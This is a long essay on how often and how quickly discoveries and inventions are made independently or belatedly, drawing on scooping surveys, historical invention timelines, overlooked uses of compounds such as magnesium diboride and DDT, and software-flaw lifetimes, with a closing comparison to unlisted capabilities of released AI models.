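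Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for technical words that were new to the field of evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Some of those papers had the same authors, and Clancy guesses that the true rate of independent discovery was 2–3%.

Evidence from physics suggests that his guess is about right. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) mapped 332,518 physics papers, placing papers close together if later research used them in similar ways. They then examined 80 highly cited papers whose nearest neighbour came from the same year. In 34 cases, the authors acknowledged an independent discovery by someone else. In another 30, the same authors had published one discovery in two papers. The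 remaining 16 were not simultaneous discoveries. If evolutionary medicine had the same ratio of independent discoveries to repeat publications, the 5.6% figure would fall to about 3%.

Patents give a much lower figure. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a contest called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) counted 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares this with roughly 6.3 million successful applications and gets a rate of 0.02%, even if every contest involved independent invention.

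Patent records probably understate how often inventors arrive at the same thing independently. According to INSEAD Knowledge, several scientific teams can share the credit for a discovery, and journals sometimes print their papers side by side, but technology has no such arrangement. An inventor who learns that a rival has already filed has little reason to file as well, so the second invention leaves no trace in the records.

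Parallel patents are not always independent. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied engineers from 53 firms who met about every two months to develop the standards for mobile phone networks. Inventors who had met in person were up to five times as likely to come up with similar inventions as those who had not. In such cases, similar inventions may be better evidence that someone mentioned the idea at a meeting than that several people were likely to find it on their own.

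### If the discoverer had given up

Clancy uses the low rate of scooping to estimate whether anyone else would publish an idea that a researcher dropped. He assumes that a project takes a year and that the chance of being scooped in that year is 2–3%. If the researcher gives up, rivals should still have that chance of publishing the idea each year. The chance that nobody publishes it in 20 years is then 67% (0.98^20) at the lower rate and 54% (0.97^20) at the higher one.

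The result depends on how long a project takes. If researchers face that 2–3% risk over two years rather than one, the yearly rate halves and the chance that nobody publishes rises to 74–82%. But the surveys may undercount rivals, because people who quit early don't appear in them. The true rate would then be higher and the wait shorter.

It also depends on the rate staying constant. As Clancy says, the rate could rise as related knowledge grows, or fall as the field moves on. Ideas that somebody is working on now are probably readier to be discovered than average, which would make a fall more likely. The record of neglected papers also suggests a fall, although it concerns recognition rather than discovery.

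The least plausible assumption is that all ideas have the same yearly chance of being published. Suppose the chance is 20.5% for 10% of ideas and 0.5% for the other 90%. The average is 2.5%, in the middle of Clancy's range. After 20 years, nearly all the popular ideas have been published, but more than 80% of all the ideas have not, compared with 60% if every idea had the average chance. An average taken from surveys therefore understates the chance for sought-after ideas and overstates it for the rest.

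Direct evidence of later rediscovery would be better than any of this, but it is hard to get because the people most able to rediscover a public idea usually read about it instead. Clancy again turns to patents. Over about ten years, examiners cited 14% of a sample of 1.4 million patents as grounds for rejecting a later application that wasn't new. He roughly estimates that at most 57% of such rejections were serious enough to block the application, so up to 8% of patents were reinvented within a decade. That is about 0.8% a year, well below the rate for papers. He puts little weight on this estimate, since some later applicants may have been copying, and others who would have reinvented something may have checked the records and stopped.

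### Why famous inventions have so many inventors

Brian Potter's count of major inventions seems to directly contradict all these low rates. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) took the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 on Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other inventors of each. He found multiple efforts for 105 of them (55%), and multiple successes or near-successes for 72 (38%).

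Potter applied a loose standard to some of the 105. He counted written descriptions of mechanisms that could plausibly have worked, such as the patent for a kind of transistor that Julius Lilienfeld filed in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied to patent its own. He also counted serious attempts that failed. The 72 meet a stricter standard and include Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, who both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain, whose jet engines first ran within about a year of each other.

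Potter tried to leave out copies. For example, Thomas Hancock developed his process for vulcanising rubber after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's, so their discoveries don't count as independent. But Potter usually trusted historians who called two efforts independent, and he admits he won't have got every case right.

He attributes the high rate to the importance of the problems. Everyone could see that steel rusted, that miners' lamps caused explosions and that gunpowder smoke was a nuisance. Such problems drew many inventors, who had the same materials and techniques and so tended to arrive at similar answers. The 190 inventions are famous because they solved problems of this kind, while the surveys cover ordinary papers and patents, most of which matter to few people.

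Other data support him. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a protein's structure would attract, using only what scientists knew before they started work. Many more teams worked on the more promising proteins, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Hagstrom's highly cited scientists were more likely to have been scooped, even after he allowed for how much they published. Clancy calculates that if the yearly chance of being scooped on an important idea is 10% instead of 2–3%, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years falls to 12%.

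Importance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Potter also allowed rivals much more time. His multiples include the electric telegraph, which was proposed in 1804 and working by 1816, while Samuel Morse began his apparently independent work in 1832. The surveys count only rivals whose work overlaps with a single project. At a rate of just 2.5% a year, there is a 40% chance that a second inventor turns up within 20 years, close to Potter's 38%. Many of his pairs were much closer together than that, so crowded races clearly contributed to his figure, but he doesn't give the intervals needed to work out how much.

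Having many inventors work on a problem doesn't guarantee a quick result. Potter reports more than 30 attempts to build a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first operated his. To judge whether the successful machine came late, we need to know when it first became feasible. Potter later estimated such dates for a range of inventions, in 2026.

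Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most at risk of going undiscovered for a long time. Clancy argues that few people work on them, so if one researcher gives up, it may be a long time before another tries. Potter is less worried, because his list includes inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiple independent discovery is still high. He concedes that this is weak evidence unless someone separates the inventions whose value was obvious beforehand from the rest. Even a sorted list would include only things that somebody eventually found.

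### When scientists couldn't read each other's work

War and politics have occasionally cut groups of scientists off from each other. These separations are the nearest thing to an experiment on rediscovery. If most discoveries are inevitable, the separated groups should keep making the same ones.

Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) of science during the First World War. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to enemy scientists' papers fell by 85%. The researchers translated the titles of papers into English and measured how similar each was to the five closest titles from the other side. Before 1914, American papers were about as similar to papers from Germany and its allies as to other American papers. The two sides' papers grew less similar each year of the war. This divergence stopped after the war, when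 the journals began to circulate again, but it did not fully reverse.

This shows that scientists who lose touch soon turn to different topics, but not that either side would have missed the other's discoveries for good. Four years is a short time, and a title reveals only a paper's subject. The war also gave each side its own urgent problems, so some of the divergence might have happened even if the post had run normally.

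The Cold War kept Soviet and Western mathematicians apart for much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012), whose work Clancy also describes, studied what happened to American mathematics when the Soviet Union collapsed and the two groups could mix freely. Soviet mathematicians were far ahead in some areas, particularly those that Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold had developed in Moscow. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet colleague and found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. American citations of Soviet papers rose sharply once the isolation ended.

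If Soviet mathematicians had produced results steadily over 40 years of complete isolation, a rediscovery rate of 2.5% a year would have left about 63% of those results still unknown in America at the end. Their arrival should then have had a noticeable effect, but neither the number of mathematics papers nor the citations to them changed much. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or that American mathematicians may already have found them. He proposes checking how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West were matched by American work. In at least one case, Diaconis's problem, two decades had passed without an American counterpart.

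## Inventions that could have been built earlier

Measuring how late an invention came requires estimating when people first had the materials, tools and knowledge to build it. Counting its rival inventors doesn't show the delay, because they may all have started long after that date.

In a 2010 Marginal Revolution post, *Ideas Behind Their Time*, the economist Alex Tabarrok used the title phrase for inventions and methods that people could have found much earlier. One of his examples is the randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a treatment. The procedure needs little more than a coin and careful records, and Tabarrok can imagine Aristotle or one of his students recommending it. Medicine's first properly randomised trial was in 1948. The example is not clear-cut, though, because judging whether a difference between two groups is more than luck takes probability theory, which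 dates only from the seventeenth century.

### Checking a single case

Many inventions that seem late needed something that didn't yet exist. In *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, argues that anyone who calls an invention late must check "every part, material, and manufacturing process" and show that none was missing. The invention must also have been practical, not just a demonstration too weak, costly or unreliable to use.

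Hero's engine shows why Crawford is so strict. In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun as steam escaped from it. Crawford cites an estimate that James Watt's eighteenth-century engine produced a quarter of a million times as much torque, or turning force. This counts against the view, which some people base on Hero's device, that the Romans could have had steam power. Crawford had suspected a large difference before he found the figure, because the clever people who worked on steam power in the 1700s would probably not have built shed-sized piston engines if a small spinning ball could do the same work.

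Crawford broke the rule in his own work on the bicycle. He described its ancestor, the dandy horse, as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies. Karl Drais had introduced this two-wheeler in 1817; it had no pedals, so riders pushed it along with their feet. The writer Nick Szabo then pointed out that it reportedly ran on brass ball bearings, which are much newer and may have been essential to reduce friction.

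The flying shuttle, invented in 1733, is a better-supported example. It let a weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord, and weaving was already thousands of years old by then. In an analysis listed by The Roots of Progress, the historian Anton Howes found no technological, economic, legal or social barrier to making it earlier.

Crawford wants evidence that people tried and fell short before concluding that an invention could not have come sooner. His model case is the electronic computer. Armies and businesses badly wanted fast calculation, and engineers had built several working machines from electrical relays. The ENIAC of 1945, which used vacuum tubes, multiplied more than 2,000 times faster than the Harvard Mark I, one of the best-known relay machines. Crawford is therefore confident that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum tube amplifier was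 invented in 1907. He is less sure about the next 38 years, because early tubes may have been too unreliable for a machine that needed 17,000 of them, or engineers may have lacked the idea.

Some wait is normal even when everything an invention needs is available, because somebody has to have the idea, find the time and money, and work through the failures. In Roots of Progress, Crawford treats the length of the wait as partly chance, with an average that depends on the period. He isn't surprised by a wait of many years for a recent invention, several decades in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, or centuries before that. The half-century between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's seems normal to him. He finds a long gap more puzzling when the invention would obviously have helped a major industry, as the flying shuttle did, than when it offers only convenience, like the wheeled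 suitcase.

### Dating 190 inventions

Crawford suggested that an economics student could fit such a model to data and identify the inventions that were measurably late. In 2026 Brian Potter did part of this work when he examined when each of about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 had become possible. He had earlier looked for rival inventors of the same inventions.

For each invention, Potter asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, for the earliest date at which a skilled team of the time could plausibly have built a working example within five years. He also asked for a later date by which this would have been straightforward. A working example is a stricter test than a written idea. Potter notes in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* that the materials of 1926 would almost certainly have stopped Julius Lilienfeld from building the transistor he patented.

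Potter excluded 24 cases, leaving 166. Of these, 90% appeared within 50 years of the straightforward date, and more than half within about 10 years. Measured from the earliest plausible date, only 64% appeared within 50 years, and 30 inventions took more than a century, including eight that took more than a millennium.

In the second part of Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), Tabarrok concludes from the study that most useful technologies arrive quite quickly once they are possible. That is a fair summary if the delay is measured from the straightforward date. But Potter's earlier date is closer to when each invention actually became feasible, and measured from then, more than a third of the inventions took over half a century. About 43 of the 166 inventions took more than 50 years only when measured from the earlier date.

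Potter's figures also give a rough hazard rate. If N inventions have not yet been made at the start of a period of t years, and M still have not been made at the end, the average rate is ln(N/M)/t. For the first 50 years after the earliest plausible date, the rate is ln(166/60)/50, or about 2% a year.

| Time since earliest plausible date | Missing at the start | Missing at the end | Average yearly rate |
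|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 years | 166 | 60 | 2.0% |
| 50–100 years | 60 | 30 | 1.4% |
| 100–1,000 years | 30 | 8 | 0.15% |

The rate falls steeply, as it does for neglected papers, but partly for a different reason. If an invention has been possible for a thousand years, then for most of that time there were few inventors, little spare money and slow communication. Its chance of being invented in any given year may have risen sharply by 1800, even though the average over the whole period is tiny.

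Potter's list starts in 1800, so something that was possible in ancient Rome can appear on it only if everyone missed it for more than a thousand years. The list leaves out anything the Romans made promptly. The eight longest waits therefore don't show what share of ancient possibilities went unnoticed for so long.

### The airplane, the stethoscope and the dandy horse

The airplane was built fairly soon after it became possible. It needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, and Tabarrok reports that such engines appeared around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for powered flight. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about 15 years later.

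Even that short delay may be an overestimate. A light engine was necessary, but a team in the 1880s would also have had to learn how to keep an aircraft stable and steer it, which took the Wrights years of work with gliders. Samuel Langley's aircraft had a far more powerful engine than theirs, yet it crashed twice in late 1903.

Tabarrok lists the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete among the inventions that came longest after they were possible. In 1816 the French doctor René Laennec rolled up some paper to listen to a patient's chest, and he later used a wooden tube. Greek doctors already listened to patients by pressing an ear to the chest. Ancient craftsmen could certainly hollow out a piece of wood, so by Crawford's checklist, the necessary parts and materials were already available.

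But a doctor also has to know what the sounds mean. Laennec spent about three years comparing what he heard in living patients with what he found when he examined the bodies of those who died. An ancient doctor with a wooden tube would have heard the same sounds without knowing which disease caused them. He could have started making the same comparisons, so the stethoscope still looks very late, but learning to use it would have taken much longer than making the tube.

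By Potter's test, the dandy horse was possible in antiquity, but it would have been of little use. It needed a fairly smooth road, carried one person and no cargo, and left the rider to do all the work. Crawford would measure the delay only from when somebody was willing to pay for one. Potter doesn't require a buyer, so he can count the same machine as many centuries late even if Crawford would consider it hardly late at all.

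A wait like this is a real delay, but it doesn't suggest that inventors overlooked anything valuable.

### How far to trust the dates

Anyone who estimates when an invention became feasible already knows what it is and how it works. The team in Potter's question might have been able to build a stethoscope once told to, but the hard part may have been thinking of it. We also know which of many plausible approaches worked, while a team of the time would have had to try several. Both effects make inventions look possible earlier than they were, so the waits look too long.

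This matters much more for estimating how likely people were to succeed than for deciding whether they had the means, because a skilled team that has to search for the right design may need well over five years.

Potter's low bar also makes reinforced concrete look late. The Romans had concrete and iron, so they could probably have set iron bars in a concrete beam and shown that it was stronger. Crawford would insist on knowing whether they could have afforded to build this way before he called the invention late. Builders had known how to make small amounts of steel for centuries, but it took cheap steel to make the skyscraper possible.

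Relying on a language model could bias the dates in either direction. Claude may overlook an obscure component, as Crawford did with the ball bearings, and give a date that is far too early. It has also learned from histories that explain why each invention arrived when it did. These histories tend to focus on what came just before the invention, so Claude may treat a recent breakthrough as the last missing requirement and give a date that is too late. That would make delays look shorter than they were, and it might explain some of the many inventions that appeared within ten years of the straightforward date.

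The model's estimates aren't blind, because its training data includes the actual date of each invention. Potter published his prompt and the full output for every invention, which makes some checking possible. Specialists could check a random sample part by part, and running the same prompt on models from other companies would at least show how far the dates depend on Claude. Agreement between models would be weaker evidence than agreement with specialists, because the models were trained on many of the same histories.

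The longest estimated waits probably contain the most errors, because missing a prerequisite can easily add centuries to an estimate. Crawford had long wondered why navies didn't signal with flags until the late 1700s, since flags are simple and captains badly needed to communicate. He then read an essay in which Howes explained that sailors needed telescopes on board to make out the flags at a distance, so signalling with them only became feasible much later. Tabarrok agrees that further study often turns up a missing precursor, and that inventions that really could have come much earlier are rare.

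Even if half of the thirty waits of over a century turned out to be shorter than that, 9% of the inventions would still have taken more than a century. It is therefore fairly safe to say that a minority of major inventions came very late, but any particular example is open to doubt until someone has checked it in detail.

### Whether waits became shorter after 1900

All 60 inventions made after 1900 came within 50 years of their straightforward date. The roughly 17 exceptions are all among the 106 earlier inventions. If the exceptions were scattered at random across the whole list, the chance that none would fall after 1900 would be well under one in a thousand.

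There is good reason to think that waits really did shorten. The twentieth century had more engineers, more research money, industrial laboratories and faster communication, all of which should shorten waits according to Crawford's model. However, the way Potter chose his inventions could produce much the same pattern even if waits had stayed the same.

The list ends in 1970, so it cannot include an invention that first became straightforward in 1930 and was made more than 50 years later. Many twentieth-century inventions depended on things that were themselves new, such as vacuum tubes, so any made after a long delay would have come too late for the list. This problem, called censoring, is worst for inventions that became possible most recently.

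A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose new inventions become possible at a steady pace from 1900 to 1970, and each then has a constant 4% chance per year of being made. Eventually, e^(−2), or 13.5%, of them will have taken more than 50 years, close to the 16% among Potter's earlier inventions. But of those made by 1970, just 1.8% will have taken that long. A historian with a list of 60 inventions made by 1970 should therefore expect about one such case rather than eight, and about a third of the time she will find none. A third of the inventions that had become possible by 1970 would not yet have been made.

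This exaggerates the effect, because some inventions made after 1900, such as the airplane, had already become possible before then. Those inventions could have had longer waits before the list ended, so the fact that none came more than 50 years after its straightforward date is some evidence of a real change. The strength of that evidence depends on how many such inventions there were.

Waits also look shorter than they are when the number of inventions that become possible each year is growing. If that number grows at a rate g, inventions that became possible recently make up a larger share of those made in any year, and their waits are necessarily short. With a constant hazard rate r, the average wait among inventions made in a given year is 1/(r + g) instead of 1/r. If both rates are 2% a year, the list will show an average wait of 25 years when the true average is 50.

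Potter's source, a Wikipedia timeline, also selects for importance, since it includes only inventions whose impact was "profound, global, and enduring". Important problems attract more inventors, which should shorten the wait in any century. But the restriction also removes many of the twentieth-century inventions that people cite as late. Wheeled luggage and role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, which Howes thinks faced no hard barrier for centuries, are too minor to qualify. The dandy horse was also a minor invention, but it is remembered as the start of the bicycle, and some twentieth-century inventions that look trivial now may come to be remembered in a similar way.

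A fairer comparison would group the inventions by when they became possible instead of when they appeared. It could compare those that became straightforward between 1800 and 1850 with those that did so between 1850 and 1900, counting only waits of up to 70 years. Every invention would then have the same amount of time to appear. If the second group still had shorter waits, the list's end date could not be the reason. Potter's published dates should make this test easy, although the groups may be small.

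However its data are grouped, Potter's study can't include inventions that are possible today but that nobody has made. Their waits could be longer than any of the 166 in the study. Tabarrok suggests one reason why some might last. A person who thinks of a simple and valuable idea is likely to wonder why nobody has done it already, and may conclude that it must have a flaw. The longer the idea has been possible, the more convincing that doubt becomes. He gives the example of "bullet time", the film effect in which the view seems to swing around a frozen moment. It needs only a set of cameras that fire together from different angles. Film-makers had occasionally tried something similar, but the effect was rare until *The Matrix* came out in 1999.

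## Unnoticed properties of existing materials, medicines and software

Sometimes a material, medicine or program already exists and people own it, but nobody has run the test that would reveal one of its uses. A released AI model is in much the same position, because its developers release it without a complete list of what it can do. These cases are therefore a closer parallel to AI than any late invention, which someone still had to think of and build.

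Unnoticed properties of existing compounds are easier to date because chemists usually publish a compound when they first make it, so nobody has to guess when a skilled team could have produced it. The remaining uncertainty is when the right test became possible.

| Substance | First made | Later discovery | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium diboride | early 1950s | superconducts (2001) | almost 50 years |
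| DDT | 1873 | kills insects on contact (1939) | 66 years |
| Sulfanilamide | 1908 | cures bacterial infections (1932–35) | 24–27 years |

### Magnesium diboride

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance once it is cold enough. Physicists spent much of the twentieth century looking for materials that do this at higher temperatures, which are cheaper to reach. By the 1970s the record for a compound of metals was about 23 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and some theorists said nothing could go higher. Copper-based ceramics broke that limit in the 1980s, but they are complicated and hard to make into wire.

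On 10 January 2001 Jun Akimitsu of Aoyama Gakuin University told a meeting in Sendai, Japan, that the simple compound magnesium diboride superconducts at 39 kelvin. According to Physics Today's *New Conventional Superconductor Found with a Surprisingly High Tc* (2001), anyone could buy the compound, a black powder, for less than $2 a gram.

The American Physical Society dates magnesium diboride to 1953. Paul Canfield and George Crabtree, writing in Physics Today in 2003, argue that everything needed to discover its superconductivity was in place more than 40 years before the discovery. In 1957 R. M. Swift and D. White published measurements of how much heat it takes to warm the compound, at temperatures down through 40 kelvin. This amount changes abruptly when a material becomes superconducting. But Swift and White had few readings and printed them as a table, and they narrowly missed the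 change, which is also smaller in this compound than standard theory would suggest.

Researchers looking for superconductors had reasons to overlook magnesium diboride. They favoured compounds containing transition metals, such as niobium, because these tend to have many electrons that can take part in superconductivity, and magnesium is not a transition metal. Their equipment was also poorly suited to making the compound. Bernd Matthias, who found several superconducting borides in the 1950s, used an arc furnace, and the physicist Zack Fisk points out that magnesium evaporates long before boron melts. Ted Geballe, who began working on superconductors in that decade, suspects that the usual procedures would have produced an insulating oxide instead.

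These difficulties explain why Matthias didn't make the compound in passing, but not why nobody cooled an existing sample and measured its resistance. The compound is also easy to make another way, by heating boron in magnesium vapour at about 900°C for a couple of hours.

Accounts differ on how Akimitsu's group came to test magnesium diboride. Physics Today reported that they were studying mixtures of magnesium, boron and a transition metal, and found that the mixtures superconducted better the less transition metal they contained. According to APS, they were trying to make a magnesium version of a calcium compound, and magnesium diboride was one of the ingredients. In both accounts they were looking for something else, although APS notes that the discoverers didn't attribute the discovery to luck. In explaining the long wait, APS remarks that "nobody bothered to cool it".

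Physicists recognised the effect almost immediately. Canfield's group posted a paper on how to make pure samples three weeks after the Sendai meeting, and within about two months physicists had posted more than 40 papers. They could explain the effect fairly quickly with a theory from 1957, but nobody had used that theory to predict it. The other metal diborides gave no clue because they don't superconduct in the same way.

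### DDT

Othmar Zeidler, an Austrian student, first made DDT in 1873 for his dissertation. Henry Leicester's biographical article *Müller, Paul* says that Zeidler published a short description the next year, with no sign that it affected living things. DDT is a weaker example of a widely owned material than magnesium diboride, because few people can have had any at the time, but any chemist could look up the recipe in a journal.

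Paul Müller, a chemist at the dye firm Geigy in Basel, started looking for a new insecticide in about 1935. He describes the search in *Über das Dichlordiphenyl-trichlor-äthan (DDT) und neuere synthetische Kontaktinsektizide* (Müller, 1949), the text of his Nobel lecture. The literature was enormous and inventors had taken out many patents, but almost none of the patented substances had reached the market. Müller wanted a poison that worked on contact, lasted a long time, cost little and spared plants and warm-blooded animals. He tested one substance after another by spraying it on flies in a glass case, and hundreds of substances failed.

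He had some clues. In his earlier tests, compounds with a particular chlorine-bearing group had sometimes shown an effect, and colleagues working on mothproofing had found that moths often died after eating compounds built around two chlorinated rings. He then read a 1934 paper by two English chemists that described how to make a compound with two unchlorinated rings and a group with three chlorine atoms. He made some in September 1939, and it killed flies. He went on to make related compounds, and the one with a chlorine atom on each ring was DDT. He therefore reached Zeidler's compound through five-year-old chemistry rather than by searching the compounds of the 1870s.

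DDT was so strong that new flies died when they touched the walls of the case, even after Müller thought he had cleaned it. He had to take the case apart and leave it outdoors for about a month. Some biologists were still unimpressed, because other insects often took hours or days to die and natural poisons had led them to expect fast results. Someone who had given DDT a quick trial in 1874 could easily have dismissed it.

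Looking at similar compounds would have helped only a little. Müller found that leaving one chlorine atom off a ring made DDT much weaker and effective against fewer insects, though a weaker related compound had led him towards DDT.

Once chemists were testing chlorinated compounds on insects, one even older than DDT proved useful too. Michael Faraday first made hexachlorocyclohexane in 1825, and by the time of Müller's lecture in 1948 it was in use as an insecticide. Its effect on insects had gone unrecognised for more than a century, and was found within a few years of DDT's. A successful search with one substance can raise the hazard rate of discovery for related ones.

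The discovery reached the outside world quickly because of the war. According to Fischer's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1948 prize, the American army treated 1.3 million people in Naples with DDT in January 1944, ending a typhus epidemic in three weeks. Müller had counted DDT's stability as an advantage. But as Leicester describes, that stability also lets DDT build up to harmful levels in some animals, which people recognised only gradually, after years of widespread use.

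### Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide's owners were actively looking for uses for it. Paul Gelmo made it in Vienna in 1908 during his doctoral research, according to the University of Bristol's *Sulfanilamide (and its relatives)*, and a patent followed in 1909. That same year the German company Bayer made it as an intermediate in dye production, according to *Historien bakom bakteriedödaren* in the Swedish Chemical Society's magazine (Kemisamfundet, 2025).

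A few years later Walter Jacobs and Michael Heidelberger, at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, were searching for drugs against bacterial infections. The National Library of Medicine's *The Making of an Immunologist* says they studied sulfanilamide and improved the way to make it. They believed that a useful drug had to be very good at killing bacteria in laboratory glassware. Sulfanilamide wasn't, so they never gave it to an infected animal. They converted it into compounds that killed bacteria well in glassware but didn't work as treatments. Heidelberger later told this story every year to his first-year medical students as a warning against relying on one theory.

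The better test, using infected animals, already existed. Paul Ehrlich had used it to find his syphilis drug Salvarsan in 1909 (Christensen, 2021, *Drugs That Changed Society*). Christensen also explains why a test outside the body could mislead. Sulfanilamide blocks an enzyme that bacteria use to make a substance they need for growth. It can therefore slow their growth without quickly killing them, and a researcher who looks only for killing may see no effect. An ingredient of yeast extract can also cancel the effect, so the result may depend on what the bacteria are fed. This would help explain why later researchers did find that sulfanilamide slows bacteria outside the body.

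Gerhard Domagk, of the German chemical group I. G. Farben, tested compounds in infected mice as well as in test tubes. In 1931 two of the firm's chemists gave him one that had no effect in test tubes but helped the mice slightly. According to the Science History Institute's *Gerhard Domagk*, the chemists made 35 more compounds over the following months before they arrived at Prontosil, a red dye with a powerful effect. On 20 December 1932 Domagk found that it saved mice given an otherwise fatal dose of bacteria. He published the result in 1935.

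That November, Daniel Bovet's team at the Pasteur Institute in Paris tried plain sulfanilamide on infected animals, by accident in Christensen's account, and found that it worked as well as Prontosil. The body breaks Prontosil down into sulfanilamide, which is the part that acts on the bacteria. Bayer's chemists had made sulfanilamide 26 years earlier, and its patent had expired, so other companies could sell it freely.

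Sulfanilamide's antibacterial effect went unrecognised for 24 years if the discovery was the effect of Prontosil in 1932, or 27 years if it was the effect of sulfanilamide itself in 1935. More importantly, some of that time passed after capable people had the substance and looked for exactly this property, but relied on the wrong test.

### Why nobody knows the typical wait

Three famous substances can't show the average delay before someone discovers a new use, and neither can famous late inventions. A fair study would take every compound that chemists first described in a given year, such as 1900, and record when people discovered each later use and which compounds never had one.

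The missing test was also only part of the problem. Cooling a pinch of powder is easy, but someone first has to know which powder to cool. Suppose chemists have 100,000 compounds and 1,000 possible tests. A laboratory running 1,000 tests a day would need about 270 years to try all 100 million combinations, and most would show nothing. If Müller had tested 300 random compounds and all had failed, he could have been fairly confident that fewer than 1% of such compounds made good insecticides (if the true share were 1%, 300 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time). His clues about chlorine mattered because they let him skip most of the list.

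### How long software flaws stay secret

Software offers something closer to a proper sample, because security researchers often record when they found each flaw that an attacker could use and when it became public. A flaw that the program's maker doesn't know about is called a *zero-day*, since the maker has had no days to fix it.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is the best-known study of how long such flaws last. RAND obtained data from a private research group on more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, along with the programs written to exploit them. Many of the flaws were still secret, so their full lifespans were unknown. Ablon and Bogart accounted for this with survival analysis, the standard method in medical trials.

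For example, suppose a group has ten secret flaws, and one becomes public after a year. The estimated share still secret is then 90%. By the end of the second year, two others have dropped out of the records while still secret, which leaves seven under observation. If one of those seven becomes public in the third year, the estimate falls to 90% × 6/7, or 77%. The two that dropped out are counted for the time they were observed. Averaging only the two that became public would give a lifetime of about two years, which is far too short.

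RAND put the average life of a flaw at 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. With a constant hazard rate and the same average, those points would be 2.0 and 9.6 years. Apart from somewhat faster exposure early on, a flaw's chance of becoming public therefore seems to have stayed nearly constant from year to year. By contrast, the chance that a neglected paper or late invention will be recognised falls steeply with time.

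The 6.9 years run from a skilled researcher's discovery of the flaw to its recognition. This period excludes the time the mistake had already been in the program, so the time from feasibility to recognition must be longer.

RAND also estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year, roughly double the 2–3% a year at which surveys suggest scientists are scooped. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the average lifetime of 6.9 years, which implies a rate of about 14% a year. A constant 5.7% would mean an average life of about 17 years. The two figures come from different calculations, and a flaw can also become public without an independent discovery, for example when a victim catches an attacker using it.

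Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found much more rediscovery in *Taking Stock* (2017). They studied over 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Between 15% and 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. Almost 14% of the Android flaws did within 60 days.

Much of the difference probably reflects how the flaws were collected. Herr and colleagues used flaws reported to the software's makers, in products that many researchers examine with similar automated tools. RAND's came from specialists who wanted flaws that others would miss, and over the years such a collection accumulates flaws that nobody else has found. The gap also shrinks if the comparison uses RAND's lifetimes instead of its rediscovery estimate. If a quarter of the flaws became public within a year and a half, about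 17% did so in the first year, which is within Herr and colleagues' range. Lifetime isn't quite the same measure as rediscovery, but the result suggests that new flaws in both samples were exposed at broadly similar rates.

### When AI models searched old code

Until recently, finding a subtle software flaw took hours of a specialist's attention, so most code never got a careful search. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in programs that experts had examined for years. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the operating system FreeBSD for 17 years, and a third had been in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to play video, for 16 years. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the mistake, because their method of testing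 couldn't show it.

These ages aren't directly comparable with RAND's 6.9 years, because they run from the writing of the code to the discovery of the flaw. They are also examples Anthropic chose to publicise, and a company describing a new model has an incentive to mention the oldest. The typical flaw it found may have been much younger.

Any search of old code will turn up many long-lived flaws, because other people have already found most of the easy ones. If a model then finds all the remaining flaws, most of them will be old, and a reader could wrongly conclude that programmers' mistakes usually last for decades.

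Still, even a single 27-year-old flaw is good evidence that something can go unnoticed in public view for that long. The source code of these programs is public, so a sufficiently patient expert could have found each flaw soon after it appeared. Almost all of a flaw's age is therefore time in which it could have been found but wasn't. The flaws were very different ages but were found in the same few months because careful searches had become easier for all of them at once. Researchers soon tried smaller models on some of the same flaws to see how much of this change depended on having the newest model.

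### How far the comparison with AI models holds

A compound or a piece of code stays the same while people examine it, so once someone has found a property, others can check it. Any laboratory with a sample of magnesium diboride and enough cooling could confirm Akimitsu's result. A programmer can usually show that a flaw is real by making the program fail. Results from a language model are often harder to confirm. A model may solve a problem with one wording of the question and fail with another, or succeed only with tools, many attempts or further training. If the extra help is large enough, the experimenters may have added an ability rather than found one, which is hardly a concern with magnesium diboride.

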